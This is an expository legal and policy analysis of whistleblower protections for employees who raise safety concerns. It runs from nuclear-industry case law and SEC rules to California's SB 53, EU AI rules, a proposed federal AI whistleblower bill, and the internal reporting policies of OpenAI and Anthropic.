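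Jolly also worried that a law protecting all internal reports might prevent a nuclear company from disciplining any engineer who disagreed with it, because almost every decision at such a company has some bearing on safety. He thought the public had another safeguard, because company officers faced penalties if they failed to report violations. His argument from the text is strong. His argument about officers is weaker, because it depends on the regulator finding out what they ignored, and inspectors who can lose their jobs for filing a report are less likely to file one.

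The Department of Labor disagreed with the ruling, and so did most courts. Earlier in 1984, the Ninth Circuit had held in *Mackowiak v. University Nuclear Systems* that companies could not dismiss inspectors for doing their jobs too well. By 1998, the Administrative Review Board was deciding such appeals for the department. In *Macktal v. Brown and Root, Inc* that year, the board noted that every federal appeals court to consider the question, except the Fifth Circuit, had accepted the Secretary's view. It also noted that the Eleventh Circuit had rejected Jolly's rule because it would let a company dismiss an employee for an internal complaint before she could take it to the regulator.

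Because the Fifth Circuit kept its rule, a worker's protection depended on where the plant was. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fact Sheet for Discrimination Cases* (1994) describes the case of Ronald Goldstein, who worked for Ebasco Constructors at the South Texas nuclear project. He took his concerns to the plant owner's quality assurance staff and to SAFETEAM, an internal office that investigated workers' concerns. His complaints included a pipe alteration done without the correct safety inspection and damage to a piece of equipment. Ebasco laid him off in April 1986, after poor performance ratings.

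The department's judge found in 1988 that Ebasco had laid Goldstein off partly for being disruptive and partly for his quality complaints, and had not proved that it would have laid him off without the complaints. The Secretary of Labor affirmed that decision in April 1992. Ebasco appealed, and in February 1993 the Fifth Circuit applied Jolly's rule again. The published entry for the Fifth Circuit's *Ebaco Constructors v. Martin* (1993) gives the result only as "vacated". The Secretary dismissed the case that August, more than seven years after the layoff. Goldstein had no legal protection for taking his concerns to an office that existed to hear them.

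Congress had changed the law four months before Goldstein lost, but too late to help him. According to the Department of Labor's *Legislative History of the Energy Reorganization Act, 42 U.S.C. § 5851* (1992), the amendments that President Bush signed on 24 October 1992 protect an employee who "notified his employer of an alleged violation" of nuclear law. They also protect an employee who refuses to take part in an unlawful practice, if she has told the employer why it is unlawful. The amendments extended the deadline for complaints from 30 days to 180.

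The amendments also made retaliation easier to prove. The employee has to show only that her report was a "contributing factor" in the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. Sarbanes-Oxley and California law now use the same test. It suits disputes like Goldstein's, in which the employer has a plausible complaint about the employee but also wants to be rid of her reports.

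To reduce delay, the amendments also require the Secretary to order the company to take an employee back while her case continues if a judge recommends a ruling for her after a hearing. A congressman who supported the amendments cited his constituent Carolyn Larry, who won before a judge in 1986 and waited until 1991 for the Secretary to order any relief.

Courts still face Jolly's question about where protection should end. Under a 2002 ruling in the Department of Labor's digest, nuclear workers need only reasonably believe that compliance with safety standards is in question. They do not have to prove a violation or cite a regulation. But several courts also require a report to concern safety "definitively and specifically". In *Sanders v. Energy Northwest* (2014), a federal court in Washington State rejected a claim by a worker who had argued with his supervisor about how severely to rate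 a breach of the plant's access rules and which department should fix it. The company had accepted that somebody should fix the breach, and the court held that a dispute over priority and depth was not a safety report.

That reasoning could hurt the evaluator even if Congress gave AI workers the same statute. Her company could say that everyone agreed to test the model and that she merely wanted a longer test. She would do better to write that the third stage checked for a particular capability, that nobody has shown the model lacks it, and that the release will go ahead regardless.

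In both the nuclear cases and *Somers*, an agency read a statute broadly to protect internal reports, and a court held the agency to the words Congress had used. A legislature that wants AI employees to report problems inside their companies should therefore name the internal recipients in the statute.

### Should an employee go inside first?

Some of the reasons for protecting internal reports are also reasons to report internally before going to a regulator. In *Poulos v. Ambassador Fuel Oil* (1987), a dispute under the Clean Air Act, the Secretary of Labor reasoned that internal reporting gives an employer a chance to correct a problem early and saves the government the cost of investigating it. He saw no principled reason to give less protection to employees who had the courtesy to tell their employers first.

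Both arguments have some force for AI. The evaluator's managers already have the facts and the power to restart the test, whereas a regulator would need to request the records and find someone who could interpret them. Even under the European directive, an authority has three months to give feedback, and she has only a week before the release.

Trade secrets are another reason to report internally, but a weaker one than companies suggest. Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The European directive also treats disclosing trade secrets as lawful if the report meets the directive's conditions. Trade secrecy is still a strong reason not to go to a journalist. It is also some reason not to go to a regulator about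 a danger that breaks no law, because the American immunity requires a suspected violation.

However, an internal report may lead to no action. It also alerts the people responsible before anyone outside the company has a copy of the evidence, and they could then rewrite the test plan or move the evaluator to another team. The Secretary made a similar point in *Poulos*, reasoning that an employer who fears a complaint to the government has a motive to silence the employee while her complaint is still internal.

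An employee who reports internally first can also lose legal protection, as Somers did. Reporting to the regulator after being dismissed is generally too late to help. The Department of Labor's digest includes a 1994 ruling, *Kahn v. Commonwealth Edison*, that a complaint filed with the NRC only after the company has acted against the employee is not protected activity. An employee who spends months appealing her dismissal internally may also miss the deadline for a legal claim.

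The benefits of internal reporting are good reasons for an employee to choose it, but they do not justify a law that requires her to report internally first. Only the company can act within the evaluator's week, while a report to an agency may secure her legal position. If she suspects a breach of law, she can file with both the hotline and the appropriate agency on the same day. Her managers may then feel that she gave them no chance to respond, which is a real drawback in a small team, but it does not reduce her legal rights.

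### The SEC's 120-day rule and its ban on gagging contracts

The SEC's whistleblower awards under Dodd-Frank depend on original information, so an employee who reports inside her company first and waits for a response risks a colleague giving the SEC the same information before she does. Under the SEC's rules, if she goes to the agency within 120 days of reporting internally, it treats her as having reported on the date of her internal report.

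Suppose the evaluator tells the hotline on 1 March that her listed employer is misleading investors about its safety tests. A colleague goes to the SEC on 1 April, and she does so on 1 June. The SEC will treat her information as if it arrived on 1 March, before her colleague's. If the company investigates and reports itself, she can get credit for what it finds, provided she meets the deadline. Taking part in the company's internal process can also increase her award.

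The 120-day rule preserves her priority for a whistleblower award, but it does not protect her job. If the company dismisses her on 15 March, before she has contacted the SEC, *Somers* prevents her from suing under Dodd-Frank, and she would have to rely on Sarbanes-Oxley or California law. An employee who fears retaliation is better protected if she writes to the SEC before she uses the hotline, or at the same time.

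A company can also discourage outside reports by contract. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 bars anyone from impeding a person's communication with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC first enforced the rule in 2015 against KBR, the successor to the company that had dismissed Atchison. KBR had made witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement that they could face discipline if they discussed the matter outside the company without the legal department's permission. It agreed to pay $130,000, although the SEC knew of no employee whom the statement had silenced. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy technology company, paid $225,000 over departure agreements that required staff to give up any SEC whistleblower award.

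Nuclear law had reached a similar position earlier. Joseph Macktal, an electrician at Comanche Peak, accepted a $35,000 settlement from Brown & Root, of which $20,000 went to his lawyers, and then challenged its terms. The Secretary of Labor found that the settlement unlawfully restricted his access to courts and agencies. The Administrative Review Board, which considered itself bound by Jolly's rule, later rejected his main claim but awarded him legal fees for challenging the terms. It also cited a 1996 Second Circuit ruling that a company breaks the law merely by offering a settlement with such restrictions. Neither these rulings nor the SEC's rule helps an employee who breaks a confidentiality agreement by speaking to a journalist.

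## What do AI laws require companies to set up inside?

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to give their safety staff a way to report dangers anonymously inside the company. European rules also call for developers to maintain reporting channels. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in Congress, would protect people who report internally but would not require companies to set up a reporting channel. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill requires an ombudsperson.

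### Which companies and employees SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must set up the internal reporting process, but the ban on retaliation applies to all frontier developers.

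It is unclear which companies pass these thresholds. In late January 2026, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, counted two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and considered only OpenAI large. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the same week, also named Google and Anthropic among the developers that Californian and European rules govern. SB 53 does not require developers to publish how much computing power they used, so employees may have to ask their company whether the law applies to it.

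The act gives its strongest protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include a model theft that leads to injury or damage, and a loss of control that injures or kills someone. LawAI points out that a court could read the definition to cover everyone who works on information security, or only the few people who work on catastrophic risk. The evaluator probably qualifies on either reading because she tests models for dangerous capabilities, but a colleague who designs the user interface and overhears her managers discussing the test probably does not.

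SB 53 does not protect contractors, whom developers often hire to attack a model in search of weaknesses, unless a court decides that they are really employees. The same goes for staff of outside organisations that test models. An earlier draft of the bill covered contractors and unpaid advisers, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, which called that scope close to ideal.

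### What counts as a reportable danger

A covered employee may report a breach of SB 53's transparency rules or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. She needs reasonable cause to believe that there is such a breach or danger.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of the following:

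- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or acting without oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes many serious dangers. It doesn't cover a model that gives terrorists excellent instructions for conventional explosives, however many people the bombs might kill. A chatbot that reinforces its users' delusions could harm hundreds of them, but the harm would not occur in a single incident. An accident that an employee expects to kill or injure 40 people is below the threshold. LawAI fears that the threshold will deter people from reporting, because nobody can calculate the toll of a new kind of risk in advance.

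The evaluator's concern may also fall outside the definition. Suppose the third stage of her test would have shown whether the model can plan a cyberattack when a person asks it to. LawAI reads the definition as excluding any attack that a human directs, no matter how large.

SB 53's transparency rules give her a better argument. They require a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If her company's framework promised the third stage, stopping the test early broke California law, regardless of the number of possible victims. This removes her main obstacle under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects only reports of illegality. The interface designer can use the same argument, because section 1102.5 covers all employees. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an employee who believes her company has misdescribed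 its test results can report that as a breach.

However, the company writes the framework, so if it promised only "appropriate" testing, two stages may be enough. It can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Developers therefore have some control over what their staff can report with legal protection. They also have a reason to commit to less, because the law penalises them for breaking their commitments.

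### How the internal process works

A large developer must provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must give the employee who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused of wrongdoing in a report.

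Directors who receive these reports will find it hard to claim later that they weren't told. This process puts the company on notice and requires an investigation, so an organisational ombudsperson could not run it.

SB 53's timetable does not help an employee who reports a concern a week before a release. The company can send its first update a month after the report and tell the directors at the end of the quarter, when customers may have been using the model for weeks. The law sets no deadline for starting the investigation and does not require the company to delay a release while it investigates.

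The act also doesn't define "reasonable". LawAI objects that a company could assign the process to its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or to an executive who might be the subject of a report. LawAI also notes that an employee may use the process if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause. An employee who reports honestly but on weak evidence therefore has no claim under SB 53 if the company works out who she is and punishes her, even though she used the process as the legislature intended. The act doesn't expressly forbid the company from trying to identify her.

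An employee who does have reasonable cause gets fairly strong remedies. She can sue under the "contributing factor" test that Congress introduced for nuclear workers in 1992, and she can recover legal fees. She can also ask for a court order while the case continues. The judge must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees. An appeal does not suspend the order. Early relief matters in AI research because someone who spends a year away from a fast-moving project loses much of what made her a useful witness.

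The state can impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation on a large developer for breaking its own framework or failing to report a critical incident, but the clause that sets this penalty doesn't mention the internal reporting process. LawAI puts the fine for breaching the Labor Code's whistleblower provisions at no more than $10,000, which is less than 0.002 per cent of the annual revenue of any company that must have the process.

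### Going to the Attorney General instead

A covered employee does not have to report internally first. SB 53 equally protects reports to California's Attorney General or a federal authority, and the Attorney General runs a hotline for them. Developers must tell covered employees about these rights, through a permanent workplace notice or in writing every year, and may not use contracts to take the rights away. The act does not protect disclosure to journalists.

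LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if the report describes a danger that breaks no law. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour.

From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the employee reports the office has reviewed. These will be the first official figures on employee reports, but they will not show how well companies' internal processes work, because a concern that stays inside a company never reaches the Attorney General. SB 53 does not require companies to publish how many reports they received or what they did about them.

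### European rules

The European Union's AI Act applies its safety duties to models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, unless the regulator grants a waiver. Article 87 links the act to the Whistleblower Directive, which requires reporting channels. According to Kodama and Chen, this gives staff enforceable protection starting in August 2026 if EU law governs their contracts. That would cover a researcher in a developer's Paris office but not the evaluator in California.

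The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI deals more with how a company treats internal disagreement. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety and security chapter, while Meta declined to sign the Code and must show compliance by other means.

Signatories commit to let staff challenge decisions about risk openly and to maintain channels for reporting concerns. They must keep their risk management staff independent and give them incentives to estimate risk correctly. Each year they must remind workers of the company's whistleblower protection policy. They promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks from their models, if that person has reasonable grounds to believe the information is true.

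The evaluator's concern fits the Code better than California's definition of catastrophic risk. The Code covers harmful manipulation and cyber offence in general, including attacks that a person directs. The promise under the Code extends to "any person" who learned the information through work for the company, which seems to include contractors. But it concerns reports to the authorities, so it does not expressly protect someone who has told only her manager. The company also makes this promise to a regulator, and an employee probably could not sue to enforce it.

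The European Commission was due to begin enforcing the Code in August 2026. Staff can already use an online whistleblower tool to write directly to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these developers.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as quite similar to SB 53, except that it requires more detailed frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. They do not compare what the two laws say about internal reporting, so their description is weak evidence that New York requires an internal reporting channel.

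Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315, but staff there may find the state's general whistleblower statute more useful. LawAI notes that the statute protects any employee who believes in good faith that her employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety. An evaluator in Illinois would not have to show that the danger meets a casualty threshold or that the company broke a commitment in its safety framework.

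### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), before the U.S. Congress, would bring a similar standard to the whole country. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors, and it protects three kinds of report:

- a breach of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI;
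- a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology;
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

The evaluator could report to a regulator, the Attorney General of the United States or a member of Congress. Inside the company, she could tell her supervisor or anyone she reasonably believes has the authority to investigate the misconduct or "take any other action" to address it. That wording might include an ombudsperson, who cannot investigate but can raise a concern with an executive. She would be more likely to be protected for going to an ombudsperson than under California's statutes.

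A whistleblower who faced retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and could take the case to a jury in federal court if there was no final decision after 180 days. She could win reinstatement, double back pay and damages that include her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights, including an agreement to go to arbitration first. The bill offers no financial reward for reporting, as Legal 500 points out.

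Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want Congress to delete the words "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that no other federal whistleblower law contains such a condition. They add that an employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, while a company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. The evaluator's managers, for example, could say that two stages of testing were the appropriate response.

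This criticism somewhat overstates the burden, because the bill protects an employee who reasonably believes that the company's conduct qualifies, without requiring her to prove that the response was inadequate. But the company could still dispute whether her belief was reasonable, and courts could take years to settle what "appropriately" means. Without those words, the bill would use the standard that has protected federal employees for three decades, which courts have already interpreted.

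Gitau and colleagues identify other gaps in the bill. Independent testing organisations often examine a model under a partnership with its developer. The bill would not protect their researchers if the developer had them punished, because they are neither its employees nor its contractors. It also would not protect people who report a breach of state law alone. If the evaluator reported only that her company had broken its framework, which SB 53 forbids, she would have no federal protection unless she also reasonably believed there was a substantial danger. Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to anyone who has access to a non-public system under a written agreement. They would also add fines of up to 1 per cent of worldwide revenue and a presumption that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation.

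The bill is before the Senate's health, education and labour committee. Its chairman, Bill Cassidy, received a letter from 22 organisations supporting the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any senator can block. Legal 500 reported that it had still not passed on 5 November. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so unless this one passes by early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

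Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators were struggling in September to agree even on a bill to introduce. Democrats then won majorities in both chambers in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the shape of any AI legislation is still unclear.

### Would federal law displace the state rules?

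Grassley's bill has no clause that overrides state law. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for a period of three years. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), the draft would also require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo two outside audits a year and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day.

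Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The sponsors have since split the draft into separate bills and moved its safety rules into one called the FRONTIER Act. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined bill in December.

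The evaluator could lose her best argument if SB 53 were displaced. If California could no longer require a developer to follow its own framework, stopping the test early would break no state law, and section 1102.5 would not protect a report about it. She would regain that protection if Congress imposed the same duty, because section 1102.5 also covers violations of federal law. SB 53's internal reporting process is in the Labor Code, separate from the transparency rules, so whether it survived would depend on whether courts treated it as regulating model development or as employment law.

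President Trump had already ordered federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The agencies can sue states and try to withhold their grants, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

### Who should receive the report?

Lawmakers disagree about how broadly to define a reportable danger, partly because of trade secrets. Secrets could reach a competitor, and LawAI warns that publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help others reproduce it. LawAI proposes defining the danger broadly but, if companies are worried about secrets, protecting only reports to a designated government office that can handle them securely. This would suit the evaluator better than a threshold of 50 casualties, because she can know whom she is telling but not how many people a model might hurt.

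A designated office would also need staff who can interpret test results, and the legal power to act on them. Without these, it might keep an employee's name confidential but do nothing about the release she reported. Building that expertise takes time. An office that holds reports from every developer would also be an attractive target for anyone trying to steal their secrets.

SB 53 gives employees a way to reach the board and the Attorney General, but it does not require the independent recipient that the 2024 open letter asked for. Its only conflict-of-interest safeguard applies to the quarterly reports to officers and directors. The evaluator's manager is not an officer or director, so the act does not stop the company from showing him her report or asking him to draft the reply.

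## What reporting channels have AI companies built?

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published rules for raising a safety concern inside the company. Their main competitors have published only parts of such rules, or none. Under OpenAI's rules, the compliance team receives safety concerns that ordinary discussion has not resolved. At Anthropic, the people who receive concerns include an officer who also approves model releases. Neither company mentions an ombudsperson in its published rules.

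### The stopped test at OpenAI

OpenAI (2026) says it opened its Integrity Line, a 24-hour hotline that takes anonymous reports, in April 2024. The company published a three-page reporting policy that October and replaced it with a thirteen-page one on 12 January 2026.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. An outside specialist hired to attack a model can therefore use it, although SB 53 probably would not protect them from retaliation.

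OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussion, because judging them takes a lot of context. It also asks people who disagree with a decision to consider whether their colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and real debate. If they did, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong." The evaluator can't tell whether they did, because nobody has explained to her team why the test stopped. Under the policy, she can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time without waiting for an explanation.

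OpenAI's next step depends on how it classifies her report. An intentional breach of the company's safety policies is misconduct, while "Noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" is an example of an "AI Safety Concern". The stopped test could be either, depending on whether her managers knew they were breaking a rule, which she cannot know. OpenAI does not specify who classifies a report that fits both descriptions.

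If OpenAI treats the report as an allegation of misconduct, it aims to acknowledge it within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the report, usually to a team from Compliance, Employee Relations or Security. An investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke the law or a company policy. The investigator then takes the findings to the appropriate manager to agree on the outcome and any discipline. Except in extenuating circumstances, the evaluator gets an update within 30 days of her report. OpenAI may also inform its board's Audit Committee if the allegations are serious.

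If OpenAI treats the report as a safety concern, Compliance reviews it with experts on the subject to find out whether "the right decision makers" have made the decision "based on sufficient information". They may conclude that the appropriate people were involved and leave the decision alone, or they may pass the concern to senior leadership, the internal Safety Advisory Group, or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI states that this process is not a formal investigation and sets no deadline for any part of it. Compliance tells the evaluator when the review is over and communicates the outcome "to the extent appropriate".

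This review could work well for her if the executive who approved the release had read a summary that wrongly described the test as complete. Compliance could tell the executive in an afternoon that managers had cut the third stage. But if the executive already knew this, listened to a researcher who objected, and approved the release anyway, Compliance could close the concern even if the experts it consulted would have run the third stage.

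OpenAI has a reasonable argument for keeping the two processes apart. Researchers often disagree about safety, and a compliance officer is not qualified to overrule them. An investigation that looks for a culprit could also make managers defensive about a decision they might otherwise have reconsidered. But neither point is a reason to leave safety concerns without deadlines. OpenAI also promises to check for conflicts of interest when it assigns a misconduct report, but makes no such promise about the experts consulted on safety concerns, so Compliance could consult the person who decided that two stages were enough.

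The evaluator would do best to describe the facts so that they fit both processes. She could write that the test plan required a third stage, that her managers knew this and stopped anyway, and that whoever approved the release may not have been told. She should include the claim about her managers only if she has grounds for it, because OpenAI does not protect allegations that the reporter knows to be false. The deadlines would still help her only a little. If she reports on Monday, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report by Wednesday, but the 30-day update would arrive more than three weeks after the release.

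### What OpenAI promises the person who reports

OpenAI defines retaliation broadly, including isolating someone or reducing her responsibilities because she raised a concern. The definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management", the kind of action that starts disputes like Ronald Goldstein's in the nuclear industry.

To qualify for protection under the policy, the evaluator must reasonably believe that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. This test is much easier to meet than SB 53's. But the policy is a company promise, and she may not be able to enforce it in court.

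OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) prohibited staff from trying to find out who had made an anonymous report through the Integrity Line. The 2026 policy omits this rule. OpenAI instead states that it cannot access the metadata of anonymous reports and that investigators can send questions through the hotline without learning the reporter's identity. These measures make a report harder to trace electronically, but a manager could still try to identify the reporter by asking around the evaluator's small team.

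If an employee gives their name when reporting a concern, OpenAI promises to share it only with people who need to know. For staff in the European Union, but not those in California, it also promises not to reveal their identity beyond authorised staff without their explicit consent, unless the law requires it.

She also has to be careful with evidence. OpenAI's list of misconduct includes taking company documents outside its computer systems, unless the law protects doing so, and setting up unauthorised communication channels. She could be investigated for copying the test logs to her own laptop in case somebody alters them, or for starting a private group chat to ask colleagues what they saw. It is safer to identify the logs precisely in her report and ask Compliance to preserve them.

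OpenAI's policy lets employees report to outside authorities without telling the company first, and it lists the California Attorney General's hotline. Employees may reveal trade secrets only in legally protected disclosures.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI company staff who want to raise concerns, had reviewed the 2024 policy and sent OpenAI thirteen recommendations. In a preliminary assessment, *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that the new version wholly or partly met eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. AIWI also called the new policy the most comprehensive published by any frontier AI company. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before the recommendations arrived, so it is unclear how much influence they had.

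The old policy sent complaints about business or policy choices, including launches, to the teams responsible for those choices. In the evaluator's case, that could have meant the managers who stopped her test. Her complaint would now go through Compliance, which is a real improvement. But AIWI found no explanation of how independent Compliance is from the legal department and executives, no way to appeal, and no commitment to publish how well the system works.

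AIWI also noticed that the policy omits some of SB 53's requirements, including monthly updates to the employee and quarterly reports to officers and directors. OpenAI must follow the law regardless, and AIWI acknowledges that the company may be doing so without having written these requirements down. But an evaluator who reads only the policy would not know that she could ask for a monthly update on her safety concern.

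### The stopped test at Anthropic

Anthropic describes three main channels for safety concerns on its Transparency Hub, which it last updated in July 2026. Staff can report incidents involving potentially harmful uses of its services through an emergency alert system, suggest safety improvements in a forum, and report possible violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy through an anonymous channel, the only one of the three with detailed published rules.

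Anthropic first published those rules in December 2025. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), staff could report anonymously through software from NAVEX, an outside supplier. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the scaling policy. Jared Kaplan held the post at the time. Complaints about the officer went to Anthropic's president instead. AIWI called the policy partial because other, unpublished policies covered misconduct and breaches of law unrelated to the scaling policy.

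Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, gives staff a wider choice of recipients. They can raise concerns with the officer or with at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If a report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

The choice matters because the Responsible Scaling Officer also approves decisions to develop or deploy models and interprets the policy. If the evaluator sent her report to the officer, she could be sending it to the person who had approved the release she wanted to delay. Choosing another executive avoids this, but that executive still works for the company that plans to launch on Monday. The board member might not be independent either, because Anthropic does not require this person to come from outside its management.

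Anthropic commits to more than OpenAI does in handling a reported safety concern. It promises to investigate promptly, take proportionate corrective action if it substantiates the report, and document the report and the investigation's findings. If the evaluator later loses her job and sues, this record could show what she reported and when.

Anthropic also gives its board quarterly updates on all such reports, including those it could not substantiate, so directors can notice if investigators keep dismissing similar complaints. If Anthropic substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly and may tell the public. That duty begins only after the finding, so the evaluator's report might reach the board before the release only if someone finished investigating it within the week. Anthropic has not published any promise to delay a release while it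 investigates, or any way to appeal.

### Which framework did the company break?

The evaluator may not get that far, because her test measured whether the model could plan a cyberattack. The capability thresholds in Anthropic's scaling policy concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. Anthropic's Transparency Hub lists cyber offence under a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company uses to comply with SB 53.

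If Anthropic stopped a cyberattack test early, it may have broken its compliance framework without breaking its scaling policy. The anonymous channel Anthropic describes publicly is specifically for reports about the scaling policy. SB 53 also requires an anonymous channel for breaches of the compliance framework, so Anthropic may well accept those reports through the same software or under an unpublished policy. An evaluator who had only the public documents would have to ask whether she could use the channel, and asking might reveal that she was considering a report. She would have a much stronger claim to use it if her test had measured whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

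The content of the scaling policy also limits what an employee can report. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as "not hard commitments". The company also makes recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. An employee who believes Anthropic has missed a Roadmap goal or fallen short of these recommendations may have a serious safety concern but no breach to report. OpenAI avoids this problem by accepting any good-faith concern that its technology could cause harm, although it promises less in return.

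Two of Anthropic's other commitments could help her. The company shares its full Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models, with at least 200 employees, and shares minimally redacted versions with all staff with regular clearance. If a report described her test as complete, she or a colleague could notice the error. Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed the scaling policy's main procedures. The reviewer could check whether Anthropic investigated complaints promptly, but would not decide whether the investigators reached the right answer.

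AIWI praised Anthropic as the first developer to commit publicly to monitoring and reviewing its reporting system, and as the first to publish a policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal. The second claim is somewhat overstated, because California had passed SB 53 less than three months earlier, although the act did not require Anthropic to publish how its process works.

The table compares OpenAI's policy of January 2026 with the commitments in Anthropic's scaling policy of July 2026.

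| | OpenAI: misconduct | OpenAI: AI safety concern | Anthropic: scaling policy breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Breaches of law or company policy, including intentional breaches of safety policy | Any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could cause harm | Possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| **Recipient** | A manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, security investigators or the Integrity Line | Colleagues and managers in ordinary discussion; Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time | The Responsible Scaling Officer or at least one executive who does not report to the officer |
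| **Independence** | Company staff investigate after a conflict check | Compliance and subject experts review; no conflict check promised | A board member is among the recipients if the report concerns the officer |
| **Anonymity** | Available, with messages in both directions | Available, with messages in both directions | Available |
| **Deadlines** | Acknowledgement in two business days, update in 30 days | None | "Promptly", with no number of days |
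| **Board access** | The Audit Committee may hear of serious allegations | Compliance may escalate to the Safety and Security Committee | Quarterly updates; prompt notice of substantiated reports of material safety risk |
| **Appeal** | None published | None published | None published |

Neither company's published rules give employees a direct route to a director, except when a report concerns Anthropic's scaling officer. Neither company has named an independent organisation to receive concerns, which the 2024 open letter had asked for.

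### The companies that have published less

In July 2025, AIWI began a campaign for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, supported by more than 35 signatories. Its open call, *AI Companies*, sorts companies by how much they disclose. A company at level 0 has revealed little more than that it has a policy. At level 1, outsiders can read the policy and see how the system works. At level 2, the company also publishes evidence of results, such as how many reports it received, what it did about them, and how many of the people who reported concerns later left.

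The campaign covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral. In December 2025, AIWI reported that the last four had published nothing or only fragments of their policies. In late January 2026, it still listed the policies of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as unpublished. No company had reached level 2. The campaign does not rate Microsoft or any Chinese developer.

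A company that hasn't published its policy may still have a good channel. Google and xAI committed to maintaining one when they signed the safety chapter of the European Code of Practice. But an evaluator considering a job at one of these companies cannot find out who would receive her report or whether she could appeal.

One company, which The Information did not name, responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. AIWI argues that companies lose nothing by publishing their reporting procedures, because the procedures contain no trade secrets. It says Heineken and the chip equipment maker ASML already publish theirs. According to AIWI, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers in its AI Safety Index, has also called on companies to publish them.

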